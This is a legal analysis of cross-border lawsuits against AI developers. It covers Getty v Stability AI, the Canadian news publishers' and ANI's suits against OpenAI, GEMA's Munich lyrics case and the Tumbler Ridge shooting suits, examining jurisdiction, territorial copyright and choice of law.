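Getty knew little of this when it sued. Only one paragraph of its claim connected the training with the UK, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Freshfields, another law firm, says Getty inferred that link from where Stability's employees were. In July 2023, before filing a defence, Stability asked the court to reject the training claim without a trial. Its founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, said he was "confident" that no employee based in the UK had ever worked on developing or training the model.

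In *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd* (2023), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of England and Wales let the claim go to trial, although she thought that the evidence, on its face, gave "strong support" to a finding that no training had taken place in the UK. According to The Fashion Law, she found that some of Mostaque's evidence might be "inaccurate, or incomplete" because it did not fit other material before her. Getty also probably did not yet have access to records of where Stability's staff and computers were, according to D Young & Co's *UK High Court AI technology infringement challenges*.

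The ruling let Getty search for proof in Stability's own files, but it found little. *A win for AI developers?* (Stait, Gaspar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Getty's case on where the training took place did not improve after Stability disclosed its documents, and that witnesses at the trial said nobody had downloaded training datasets in the UK. Getty may also have moved too slowly. It did not apply to rely on a detailed statement about the training until 15 April 2025, eight weeks before the trial. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the judge made clear that Getty should have prioritised amending its claim once it had the documents.

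The trial opened on 9 June 2025. Before closing submissions, Getty dropped the training claim, accepting that it had no evidence of training in the UK. It also dropped its claim over pictures the model had generated, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the examples, which gave Getty most of what the court could have ordered. Getty dropped a related claim over its database as well.

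In a ruling of 16 December 2025 on the final order in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the High Court of England and Wales dismissed the claims Getty had abandoned. The judge also wanted the order to record that Getty had pursued them until closing submissions before dropping them, so that nobody could suggest, "in the UK or elsewhere", that she had decided them. Getty already had a case pending in California. The judge made no finding on where the training took place, because Stability never asked the court for a declaration on that point.

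### Whether the model is a pirated copy

Getty kept one copyright claim that did not depend on where the training happened. The 1988 Act makes it unlawful to import an "infringing copy" for business purposes, or to sell or distribute one, if the person knows or has reason to believe that it is infringing. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Parliament had goods such as counterfeit books in mind. Stability had made Stable Diffusion available for download in the UK, and Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because training it there would have involved unlawful copying.

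Stability replied that an "article" must be a physical object. The judge disagreed. The Act defines copying to include storage "in any medium by electronic means", and she saw no reason to exclude cloud storage, which did not exist in 1988. A narrower reading would leave authors unprotected whenever people copied and sold their work only in electronic form.

Getty lost on the meaning of "copy". Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into a picture, but the weights do not store the training pictures. One training dataset took up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the first version fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file. Getty accepted that the weights stored none of its photographs. It argued that the only test under the Act was whether making the article infringed copyright, and that making the model had involved copying. It relied on *Sony v Ball*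 (2004), in which a memory chip that held copied data for a fraction of a second was an infringing copy. The judge in that case had said it did not matter whether the chip kept the data.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith read that case differently, because the chip had briefly contained a copy and the weights never had. On her reading, a historian who illegally photocopies library books for her research has infringed copyright, but the history she writes is not a pirated copy of them.

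Getty's concession about the weights strongly influenced this result. The expert witnesses agreed that Stable Diffusion can memorise some training pictures and reproduce them almost exactly, but there was no evidence that it had memorised any of Getty's. Claimants who could show that the model had memorised their own pictures would have a better argument. A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised German song lyrics.

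The judge gave Getty permission to appeal because reasonable lawyers could differ on a point that no court had considered for an AI model. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal cannot revive the training claim, but if Getty wins, a developer that distributes its model in the UK could be liable regardless of where it trained the model.

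Even a victory for Getty might not help against a model that stays abroad. Stability also ran Stable Diffusion on computers outside the UK, and British customers used it through a web page called DreamStudio. It never published the weights of a later version, 1.6. If the weights never enter the country, it is hard to see what anyone has imported. A victory could therefore give developers a reason to keep their models on foreign servers instead of publishing them, which would not help photographers.

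### The watermarks

Getty's one success in London was on trade marks. Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with a garbled Getty Images or iStock watermark, because many of its training pictures carried one. The court rejected Stability's argument that its users were responsible for what they generated (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

According to Shoosmiths' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the finding covered the iStock marks in version 1, but only when people used that version through Stability's own platforms, and a limited infringement of the Getty Images marks in version 2. It did not cover copies of version 1 that people downloaded from the Munich researchers' pages. Stability has since retired all the versions concerned.

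But the trade mark claim succeeded even though DreamStudio's computers were outside the UK. Trade mark law covers the use of a sign in the course of trade in the UK, and a company can use a sign there by offering a service to British customers from servers abroad. The judge refused Stability permission to appeal against her findings about its activity in the UK, saying the evidence supported them.

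### From Delaware to San Francisco

In Delaware the parties did not get past jurisdiction. Stability AI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation and therefore at home there, but its English affiliate is not. The English company argued that the Delaware court had no power over it and that the case could not continue without it. It asked the judge to dismiss the case or, failing that, to transfer it to Northern California. The court allowed Getty to gather evidence about the English company's links with Delaware, but had not settled the question of jurisdiction by the summer of 2025.

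Stability accepted that it could be sued in Northern California, which also helped it in Delaware. A federal rule lets plaintiffs sue a foreign company in any federal court if no state has jurisdiction over it, and accepting one state's jurisdiction makes that rule unavailable. Stability was already defending a class action that a group of artists had filed in San Francisco in January 2023. Managing IP's *AI platforms score early win in copyright class action* reported that a judge there dismissed most of the artists' claims that October. He let their main copyright claim proceed after they rewrote it.

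On 14 August 2025 Getty withdrew the Delaware case and filed a new one in San Francisco, in the court that Stability had proposed in 2023. A plaintiff can withdraw by simple notice only before the defendant answers the complaint or asks for summary judgment, so after two and a half years Stability had not yet had to respond to the accusations in detail. The time limit for suing may have influenced the date. American copyright claims generally expire after three years, a withdrawn case does not usually pause that period, and the third anniversary of Stable Diffusion's public release was eight days away.

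Stability then asked Judge Trina Thompson to dismiss six of Getty's seven claims, all but the copyright claim. On 23 April she dismissed one, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026). That claim alleged that the garbled watermarks were false copyright information. Getty had to show that Stability intended them to help or hide infringement, but its complaint seemed to concede that they were a side effect of training. She gave Getty until 7 May to rewrite the claim. The trade mark and unfair competition claims went ahead with the copyright claim, which will probably depend on fair use.

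Stability's London defence is awkward for it in California. Its 2023 evidence pointed to development in the United States, as Pinsent Masons reported, and Getty must show that to use American copyright law. According to Travers Smith, Getty has said it will rely on findings of fact from the London case, including that its works were used for training in the United States. But the judge made no finding about where the training took place, so Stability's own evidence may be more useful to Getty than her judgment.

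### What a developer can move and what it cannot

*AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (University of London, 2026) concludes that a developer can escape UK copyright law by training its model abroad. The High Court did not rule on this, but it follows from the wording of the 1988 Act, and Getty dropped its training claim because of it. The connecting factor for training is therefore where the computers make the copies, which the developer chooses. It can train abroad without moving any staff by renting processors in another country, as companies routinely do for price and capacity.

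There is no sign that Stability chose its cluster to avoid English copyright law. The United States would have been an odd choice for that purpose, because a developer planning around copyright could train in a country whose exceptions expressly permit it. Such a developer would also need to be careful about where its engineers worked. Professor Farid, one of the expert witnesses, said that developers typically keep a training dataset on a desktop or laptop during early work, and an engineer who did that in London would be copying in the UK.

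The developer also holds the evidence of where the copying happened. Getty could only infer the location when it sued, and took more than two years of litigation to learn that it was wrong. After the judgment, Getty said it had spent "millions of pounds" on a single company that it must still pursue "in another venue", according to BusinessCloud. It asked governments for stronger transparency rules. A duty to disclose training data would let a photographer find out where the copying happened before suing, though it would not change which country's law applies.

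Developers have less control over where people use their products. Stability could not move its British customers, and foreign servers did not protect it from the trade mark claim. But blocking certain prompts ended the claim over generated pictures without Stability paying damages. The block protects Getty against close copies of its photographs but earns it no licence fee for the training. A developer that publishes its model for people to run on their own computers is also harder to hold responsible for each picture.

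The same issue has reached the EU's highest court in a case about Google's Gemini chatbot. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has suggested Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright. The judges do not have to follow that advice, but if they do, a developer that trained its model in Oregon could still be liable in Europe for the news articles its chatbot reproduces there, though not necessarily for the many more articles used to train it.

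## Canadian news publishers against OpenAI: suing a foreign developer at home

In 2024 a group of Canadian news publishers sued OpenAI, an American developer, in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice over training that OpenAI says it did outside Canada. They attempted something harder than Getty, which sued Stability in Stability's own country and still could not show that any training had taken place there.

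The group includes the Toronto Star, The Globe and Mail, Postmedia, The Canadian Press and the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada. They allege that OpenAI copied their articles without permission, bypassed the technical measures protecting them, broke their websites' terms of use and profited unfairly as a result (unjust enrichment). They named ten OpenAI companies as defendants.

### Why Ontario, and why not

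The publishers could have sued in San Francisco or Manhattan, as American authors and newspapers had, but Ontario offered better terms on damages. Canadian law lets a copyright owner claim between C$500 and C$20,000 for each work infringed commercially, without registering the work or proving a loss. The American minimum depends on registration, and Canadian newspapers had little reason to register daily news in the United States. A claim over 100,000 articles would start at C$50 million in Ontario, although a judge can go below the minimum if the total would be grossly out of proportion to the infringement.

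Canada also has no general fair use defence. Its equivalent, fair dealing, covers only purposes listed in the statute, such as research, education and news reporting, so OpenAI has to show that training falls under one of them. The contract and unjust enrichment claims are probably safer in Ontario too, because American federal copyright law often displaces similar state-law claims.

OpenAI wanted an American court for much the same reasons. In the United States, it could have argued that American law, including fair use, governed copying on American computers, and it was already producing the relevant evidence in New York. It told the Ontario court that it was not located in the province, did no business there, and had crawled the web and trained its models elsewhere, according to The Canadian Press' *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario* (2025).

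### Justice Kimmel's decision

In November 2025 Justice Kimmel refused to dismiss *Toronto Star v. OpenAI*. She first considered subject-matter jurisdiction, a court's power to hear a type of dispute. According to JD Supra's *No Office, No Problem*, OpenAI argued that she lacked this power because the alleged infringement happened outside Canada. She answered that a superior court can hear any kind of claim unless a statute or an arbitration agreement takes that power away. Nobody relied on an arbitration clause, and nothing in the Copyright Act removed the contract or unjust enrichment claims from her court. The reach of Canadian copyright law might decide who won, but she thought it did not affect whether she could hear the case.

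Personal jurisdiction was harder to establish. The publishers needed at least one of the connections listed in *Van Breda*, the case about the two Cuban holidays, and Justice Kimmel found several.

She held that some of the OpenAI companies carried on business in Ontario. According to Lenczner Slaght's *Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies* (2025), an account by the publishers' own law firm, she relied on activities that did not require an office there. These were the web crawlers that collected data from Canadian sites, the prompts from Ontario users that helped improve the models, and OpenAI's advertising and contracts in the province. She followed *Equustek*, in which British Columbia's courts had taken jurisdiction over Google even though its servers and staff were elsewhere.

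The judge also found a good arguable case that some of the companies had committed wrongs in Ontario by crawling, scraping and training on the publishers' articles. This is a low standard, which judges apply to the claimant's allegations before a trial has tested the evidence. She relied on *SOCAN*, a Supreme Court of Canada decision on music royalties, under which Canadian copyright law can cover an internet transmission that starts or ends in Canada.

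The remaining connection was a contract. The publishers' websites carry terms of use, and Justice Kimmel accepted as arguable that OpenAI had agreed to them by using the sites. Developers usually write the contract that names a convenient court, as Perplexity did when it tried to hold Dow Jones to its user agreement, but in the Ontario case the claimants had written the contract. If other judges follow her, any publisher with a website will be able to create a connecting factor at home by posting terms of use.

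A claimant must generally show a connection to the forum for each defendant separately. Justice Kimmel released four of the ten companies from the suit and kept six, including OpenAI Inc, the parent organisation, and OpenAI OpCo, the operating company. Some of the companies had arguably profited from what their subsidiaries did in Ontario. Losing the other four probably makes little difference to the publishers, since they can still pursue the company that runs ChatGPT.

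OpenAI fell back on forum non conveniens, which required it to show that an American court was clearly more appropriate. Justice Kimmel thought the relevant factors, individually and together, pointed to Ontario. She also thought the fair working of the Canadian legal system favoured letting Canadian authors sue foreign companies in Canada for breaches of Canadian law. An American judge might well have decided differently, because so many of the engineers and documents are in the United States.

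A Canadian claimant cannot always sue at home. Four months earlier, the Supreme Court of Canada had ruled in *Judgment on appeal* (2025) that Ontario could not hear a Canadian traveller's claim against foreign companies over an injury abroad. The traveller had gone to the defendants' country, whereas OpenAI had sent its crawlers to the publishers' websites.

### Sookman's objections and the appeal

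The lawyer Barry Sookman thinks that Justice Kimmel missed important precedents on all three connections. He cites two later Supreme Court of Canada decisions, *Chevron* and *H.M.B. Holdings*, which he reads as requiring a physical presence to carry on business. He also argues that *SOCAN* concerned the right to communicate a work to the public, while training involves the right to reproduce it. Federal judges held in *Sirius* and *Maier Estate* that the location of a reproduction depends only on where someone fixes the copy in material form. If so, copying a Toronto article onto a server in Iowa would not infringe the reproduction right in Canada.

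He objects to the contract finding because nobody had examined whether OpenAI knew of the terms or accepted them. A person can read a notice at the bottom of a page, but the same cannot be assumed of a crawler fetching thousands of pages. In a 2016 case over a paywalled news service, a federal judge refused to enforce terms that the publisher had not brought to its subscribers' attention.

The point about physical presence looks strong, because *Van Breda* required actual presence and left online trade undecided, but OpenAI would have to defeat every connection to Ontario. The reproduction argument is also less complete than it seems. Stephens says in *No Surprise*, a blog post on the ruling, that the case involves the right to communicate works to the public as well as the right to copy them. *SOCAN* applies much better to the answers ChatGPT sends to readers in Ontario than to training.

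The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026), which gave the result but not the judges' reasons. Sookman's objections did not stop the case, though the judges may not have answered them. OpenAI can still ask the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal, normally within 60 days.

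Other claimants sued without waiting for the appeal. VerticalScope sued OpenAI in May 2026 over the scraping of its content. *VerticalScope sues OpenAI, claims AI giant infringed copyright by scraping content* (Mach, 2026) described the suit as only the second known Canadian copyright claim against the company outside the class actions. In October, news publishers sued Anthropic in Ontario too, according to *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

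### Whether Canadian copyright law covers copying abroad

Justice Kimmel allowed the case to proceed in her court but did not decide whether Canadian copyright law, the basis of the publishers' main claim, covers training in another country. Sookman notes that OpenAI had not used any of the procedural rules that would have required the judge to decide this. She made clear that OpenAI could raise the point later, and it can also still argue that the Copyright Act displaces the contract and unjust enrichment claims.

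A ruling from another Canadian court suggests that it may not. On 24 November 2026, eleven days after the Ontario appeal failed, the Federal Court struck out a class action by four authors against Meta because the copying and training for its Llama models took place in the United States, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026). The result fits the federal decisions that Sookman cites.

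Federal Court decisions do not bind Ontario judges, but they carry weight on copyright. The publishers have two advantages over the authors. They can point to OpenAI's crawlers taking articles from Canadian websites, and they have claims for breach of contract and unjust enrichment, which the territorial limits of copyright law may not defeat.

Meta made the same argument in October 2026 against similar suits in British Columbia and Quebec. Some of the Canadian class actions against AI developers overlap. Smart & Biggar's *Top five 2025 trends in Canadian copyright law* describes a Quebec action that is on hold until a case against the same defendant in British Columbia ends. In another Quebec action, lawyers have limited the class to Quebec residents, and a related Federal Court case excludes them. Because several Canadian courts can hear the same claim, they can reach different answers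 about foreign training before the Supreme Court of Canada rules on it.

### Delhi: jurisdiction for the publisher, fair dealing for OpenAI

The Indian news agency ANI also sued OpenAI at home, in the Delhi High Court. On 24 July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal gave an interim ruling on whether to restrain OpenAI before trial. AZB & Partners' *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026) calls it India's first judicial examination of how territorial jurisdiction applies to AI training across borders.

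He had less trouble with jurisdiction than Justice Kimmel did, largely because India's Copyright Act lets a copyright owner sue where it has its own place of business, and ANI's registered office is in Delhi. OpenAI also had users and paying subscribers in the city, according to a note on the ruling by BananaIP, an Indian intellectual property firm. In reply, OpenAI cited its terms of service, which name the San Francisco courts, and Getty's abandoned training claim in London, according to Mondaq.

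Justice Bansal rejected both arguments. He treated storage on American servers as the last step in a chain that began when OpenAI accessed ANI's articles in India and sent them abroad, and he would not separate that step from the rest. On that reasoning, where the articles came from matters as well as where the computers are, and a developer cannot change the articles' origin by training abroad. The difficulty is that reading a public web page is lawful, so the only unlawful part of the chain may be what happened abroad.

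ANI still lost. Justice Bansal held that temporary copies count as reproduction, but that training was, on a preliminary view, fair dealing for research. *From CCH to ChatGPT* (Geist, 2026) notes that the judge relied on *CCH*, a 2004 Supreme Court of Canada decision that treats fair dealing as a user's right and accepts that commercial research can qualify. ANI had also offered no evidence of lost subscribers or revenue. Geist thinks Canadian law already shows how to decide AI training cases, and he opposes a proposal to require authors' consent, so he isn't neutral. But the Ontario publishers, who avoided American fair use, could find that a Canadian precedent protects OpenAI almost as well.

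Both sides have appealed. The Delhi High Court issued notice of ANI's appeal in September (Thapliyal, 2026, *Delhi High Court Issues Notice On ANI's Appeal*). OpenAI, despite having won, filed a challenge on 21 November to the finding that Indian law applies. It argues that merely accessing content does not infringe copyright and that the training claim "concerns acts occurring entirely outside the territory of India", according to Reuters' *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026). The court listed that appeal for 5 December. Reuters owns 26% of ANI but says it plays no part in the agency's business. Although the finding did OpenAI no immediate harm, the company has good reason to fight it, because a different judge might take a narrower view of fair dealing.

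### Munich: the lyrics inside the model

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, avoided much of the argument about where training happens. It sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that the models had memorised the lyrics and therefore contained copies of them. It also held OpenAI, not the users who wrote the prompts, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. German law permits some copying for text and data mining, but the court did not apply that exception to memorised works.

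Jurisdiction is relatively easy in a claim like this. European courts can generally hear a case about online infringement if people in their country can open the material, at least for the harm done there, and anyone in Munich could ask ChatGPT for the lyrics. The answers infringed copyright in Germany regardless of which country's servers produced them. The finding that the model itself contains a copy is harder to tie to Germany, since that copy exists on the machines that hold the model. A developer that kept its models off German machines could argue that the copy was never in Germany, although it would still be liable for the answers.

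GEMA's approach works only for texts that a model has memorised. Song lyrics are short and appear on many websites, so a model is much more likely to memorise them than an ordinary news report. The Delhi judge compared ChatGPT answers with ANI's articles and found no substantial copying. He thought the answers probably came from live web searches, which ANI had not complained about. The Ontario publishers may face the same problem.

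### Collecting the money in California

If the publishers win C$100 million in Toronto and OpenAI does not pay, they could try to collect from its assets in Ontario, including money that local business customers owe it. But most of its assets are in the United States, and to reach those the publishers would have to ask a California court to recognise the judgment.

California's statute requires judges to recognise a final foreign judgment for a sum of money, without retrying the case, unless one of a list of exceptions applies. One exception covers foreign courts that lacked personal jurisdiction over the defendant. That exception does not apply if the claim arose from business that the defendant did through an office in the foreign country, which does not describe OpenAI's crawling. Judges can accept other grounds for jurisdiction, however, and OpenAI's Canadian customers and advertising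 would help the publishers. If OpenAI defends the case on its merits in Toronto, the publishers can also argue that it has submitted to the court's jurisdiction.

Another exception covers judgments that offend American public policy, and OpenAI could use it to raise fair use. *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2022) concerned a French award of €2 million against a San Francisco publisher who had reproduced photographs of Picasso's works. He argued that enforcing the award would offend the American policy behind fair use, but the Ninth Circuit rejected that defence because it did not think his copying was fair use. If American judges finally decide that training on news articles is fair use, OpenAI will have a stronger form of this argument. Courts do not normally refuse recognition merely because two countries' laws differ, so the news publishers would still have a reasonable chance.

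A Canadian order to delete the publishers' articles, or to stop using a model trained on them, would be harder to enforce in California than an award of damages, because the state's statute covers only money judgments. In *Equustek*, on which Justice Kimmel relied, the Supreme Court of Canada in 2017 upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Within months, a federal judge in California barred enforcement of that order in the United States.

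A claimant who wins in California avoids these obstacles, which is one attraction of suing there, as Canadian victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting have done. The publishers may not need a California judge, because OpenAI sells subscriptions in Canada and would find it hard to keep doing so while refusing to pay a Canadian judgment. A small developer with few Canadian customers would feel less of that pressure, so a claimant should probably check where such a company keeps its money before choosing to sue at home.

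## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: Canadian victims in a California court

The Canadian news publishers sued OpenAI at home, where copyright law allowed substantial damages. The families of Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, could expect far less there because provincial law gives parents almost nothing for the death of a child. They are suing OpenAI in San Francisco, where it has its head office, and OpenAI wants them to sue in British Columbia instead.

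On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. Eight months earlier OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The company reviewed and closed the account but did not tell the police. She opened another one, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

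The two sides disagree about why OpenAI did not call the police. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's reviewers thought she posed a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that public relations played any part, and the company says the threat did not meet its threshold for a report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. No court has tested the allegations.

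### From British Columbia to San Francisco

Maya Gebala, who was 12, survived three gunshot wounds but was left with a brain injury and paralysis on one side of her body. On 9 March, her family sued OpenAI in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, the province's main trial court (Associated Press, 2026). They soon withdrew that case. On 29 April, they and the families of other victims filed seven suits in the federal court in San Francisco, represented by Edelson PC, an American firm that specialises in suing technology companies. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, said they would probably seek more than US$1 billion, according to CP24's *Tumbler Ridge families seek US$1 billion in OpenAI lawsuit*.

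Thirty more suits followed in September, from students, teachers and a principal who were at the school. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for them because it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province announced its own suit in the same court on 21 September, and the local school district also sued. By November there were 41 cases.

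Niki Sharma, then the attorney general, explained the provincial government's decision to sue abroad by telling reporters that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report the account, as Weichel (2026) wrote in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. The plaintiffs rely most on that connecting factor, the place where the company made its decision, while OpenAI relies on the place where the shooting happened.

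### Damages in British Columbia

John Rice, a Vancouver lawyer for the families, explained their financial reasons for suing in California (Mach, 2026, *Broader remedies, no caps on damages*). In 1978 the Supreme Court of Canada limited damages for pain and suffering to C$100,000, even for the most catastrophic injuries. In the leading case, *Andrews v. Grand & Toy*, the judges reasoned that no sum can make up for such a loss and worried that society would bear the cost of very large awards. Inflation had raised the limit to about C$475,000 by July 2026. California has no general limit of this kind.

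Punitive damages are also much lower in Canada. Rice puts the largest award in a Canadian civil case at C$1.5 million, and says that even ten times as much would not punish a company that raised more than $100 billion in its latest funding round. In at least one case the award was larger, when a Quebec judge ordered tobacco companies to pay C$131 million in punitive damages in 2015. But that was a class action under Quebec statutes, so C$1.5 million is a better guide to what a family could expect in Vancouver.

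Bereaved parents have the most to gain from suing in California. British Columbia's Family Compensation Act mainly compensates relatives for the financial support the dead person would have provided, and a 12-year-old does not support a family. The families' law firm says that the estates of the murdered children cannot claim damages against OpenAI in the province, and that most of the children's relatives would recover nothing. In California, parents can claim for the loss of a child's love and companionship. Christopher Robinette, a law professor in Los Angeles, told CFJC Today that he was not surprised by the families' choice.

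Rice concludes that Californian damages "massively" exceed anything available in Canada. He is right about the bereaved parents, but he overstates the difference for a survivor like Maya Gebala. The Canadian limit covers only pain and suffering, and the 1978 decision that set it also required full compensation for future care and lost earnings. For a child with permanent brain damage, care alone could cost several million dollars, which she could recover in Vancouver as well as in San Francisco.

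### How American judges decline foreign cases

OpenAI cannot dispute jurisdiction in its home state, so it relies on forum non conveniens, which was its fallback argument in Ontario. An American federal judge first asks whether the foreign court is available and offers an adequate remedy. If so, she weighs the parties' convenience, including where the evidence is and whether witnesses can be forced to testify. She also weighs public interests, such as the burden on local jurors, the difficulty of applying foreign law, and which community has the greater stake in the dispute.

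In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno*, the 1981 decision on the Scottish air crash, these considerations favoured Scotland. The wreckage and the witnesses to the accident were there. The manufacturers also wanted to blame the pilot and the plane's operator, but could not bring the operator or the pilot's estate into an American trial. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the families' argument that the United States had an interest in deterring its manufacturers from making defective products, but thought an American trial would add very little deterrence beyond that of a Scottish one. That reasoning is awkward for the Tumbler Ridge families, who argue that Canadian damages are too small to deter OpenAI.

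The Bhopal litigation is even closer to their situation, because there too a foreign government sued in the United States. In December 1984 gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed more than 2,000 people within days. Union Carbide, an American company, owned just over half of the Indian company that ran the plant. India's parliament gave the government the sole right to represent the victims, and the government sued Union Carbide in New York. It argued that Indian courts were too slow and too inexperienced in mass injury claims to deal with the disaster.

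In 1986 Judge John Keenan dismissed the case anyway. He found that most of the evidence was in India, that Indians had run the plant, and that India had a much greater interest in the outcome. He rejected the Indian government's argument that its own courts were inadequate. As conditions of the dismissal, Union Carbide had to submit to those courts, pay whatever they finally awarded, and accept American rules on disclosure. An appeals court kept only the requirement to submit to the Indian courts. The Indian government sued in Bhopal for more than $3 billion and settled in 1989 for $470 million.

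Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the Tumbler Ridge cases, must follow the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Its precedents help both sides. In *Lueck v. Sundstrand* (2001), it ruled that victims of a New Zealand air crash should pursue their claims in New Zealand, although that country compensates accident victims through a public scheme and bars most suits for damages. In *Carijano v. Occidental* (2011), it revived a claim by Peruvian villagers against an oil company based in Los Angeles. A Californian environmental group had joined the villagers as a plaintiff, which strengthened their case for suing in an American court. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have no local co-plaintiff of that kind.

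Dismissal often ends a case in practice. The law professor David Robertson surveyed lawyers in the 1980s and found that fewer than four per cent of cases American judges had dismissed on this ground ever reached trial abroad. Many of those plaintiffs probably had no lawyer at home who would work without advance payment. The Tumbler Ridge families have a Vancouver firm and the support of their government, so they could probably continue in British Columbia. But OpenAI would have much less reason to offer a large settlement there.

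### OpenAI's case for British Columbia

OpenAI filed its first motion in early September, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). It argued that the victims, police officers, mental-health providers and school officials were in British Columbia, along with much of the evidence about what caused the shooting. A California court, it said, could not compel those people to testify. It also said the suits would overlap with Canada's examination of its own institutions. In motions quoted in Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI called California's interest in regulating companies based there "generalized".

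The argument about evidence has force. The province's complaint alleges that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the shooting. To prove that, the plaintiffs need to show what officers would have done with the information in June 2025, what they already knew about the shooter, and whether they could have kept her from getting guns. OpenAI will want to question those officers, and may want to argue that the police or the health service missed warnings of their own. In *Piper*, the manufacturers' inability to bring other parties into the case counted heavily against an American trial.

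But the province and the school district have weakened this argument by suing in San Francisco. Because they are now parties, the judge can order them to produce documents and make their officials available. OpenAI would still have trouble getting evidence from the RCMP, which is a federal force, and from private doctors. California judges can ask Canadian courts to take evidence from unwilling witnesses, but the process is slow and a jury would usually see a recording instead of the witness.

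The individual plaintiffs replied on 5 November that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's rules could leave some families with little more than funeral expenses (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The first argument seems stronger. The people running the Bhopal plant were in India, whereas OpenAI's employees decided in California what to do about the account. Parents who would recover only funeral costs can fairly argue that British Columbia offers them no real remedy, which is the exception *Piper* allows, but *Lueck* is a serious obstacle. A badly injured survivor could hardly use the exception at all.

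In the news publishers' case, by contrast, OpenAI argued unsuccessfully that Ontario's courts had no jurisdiction over it. A company can object to one province's courts and accept another's, so the two positions are not strictly contradictory. An American judge who dismisses a case in favour of a foreign court would normally first require the company to accept that court's jurisdiction and give up any defence that the new suit is too late.

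The press had reported no ruling on the forum by 5 December 2026. OpenAI had filed a further motion on 18 November, asking the judge to dismiss all 41 cases on their merits.

### Whose law a Californian judge would apply

Even if Judge Corley keeps the cases, the families may not receive damages under California law. A federal court that hears state-law claims uses the choice-of-law rules of the state where it sits, and California uses the governmental interest test. Under this test, the judge asks whether the laws of the two places differ on a particular issue. If they do, she asks whether each place has a real interest in applying its own law to these facts. If both do, she applies the law of the place whose interest would suffer more if its law were not applied.

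Two older cases involving Mexican victims and California drivers show how the test applies to limits on damages. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), a Mexican man died in a car crash in California, and the law of his home state would have limited his family's damages to less than $2,000. California's highest court applied California law. It reasoned that Mexico's limit protected defendants from excessive claims and no defendant was Mexican, while California wanted to deter careless driving on its roads. In *Hernandez v. Burger* (1980), the crash happened in Mexico, and a California appeals court applied the Mexican limit, reasoning that a country has the main interest in regulating conduct within its borders.

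The Tumbler Ridge facts partly resemble each of these cases. As in *Hurtado*, the defendant is Californian and the main conduct the plaintiffs complain about took place in California. As in *Hernandez*, the victims were hurt in their own country. A judge who focuses on the decision made in a San Francisco office would probably apply California law, while one who focuses on the shooting and the sale of the product in Canada could well apply British Columbia law.

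OpenAI's best precedent is *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010). A worker breathed asbestos in Oklahoma while helping to install a boiler, later moved to California, and became ill there. His claim was too late under Oklahoma law but not under California law. California's highest court applied Oklahoma's time limit, reasoning that a state that limits liability for business done on its territory has an interest in extending that limit to outside companies. OpenAI could argue that British Columbia's limits also protect foreign companies with customers there. The families would answer that their case is different because OpenAI did not make its decision in British Columbia, whereas the asbestos exposure happened in Oklahoma.

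The province's suit also helps the families here, because it is hard to argue that British Columbia needs to protect OpenAI from large awards when its own government is seeking one. But judges look mainly at a law's purpose, and the legislature has left the Family Compensation Act in place despite a long campaign to change it. Amending the act could give future victims less reason to sue in San Francisco.

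Because the test applies to each issue separately, Judge Corley could use British Columbian law for the parents' losses and Californian law for punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. She could also use Californian law to decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court held that a psychotherapist who learns that a patient is dangerous may have to take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argued in an October filing that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor the chatbot is a licensed psychotherapist. Such a duty is less settled in Canada, so Californian law may help the families establish liability as well as affect their damages.

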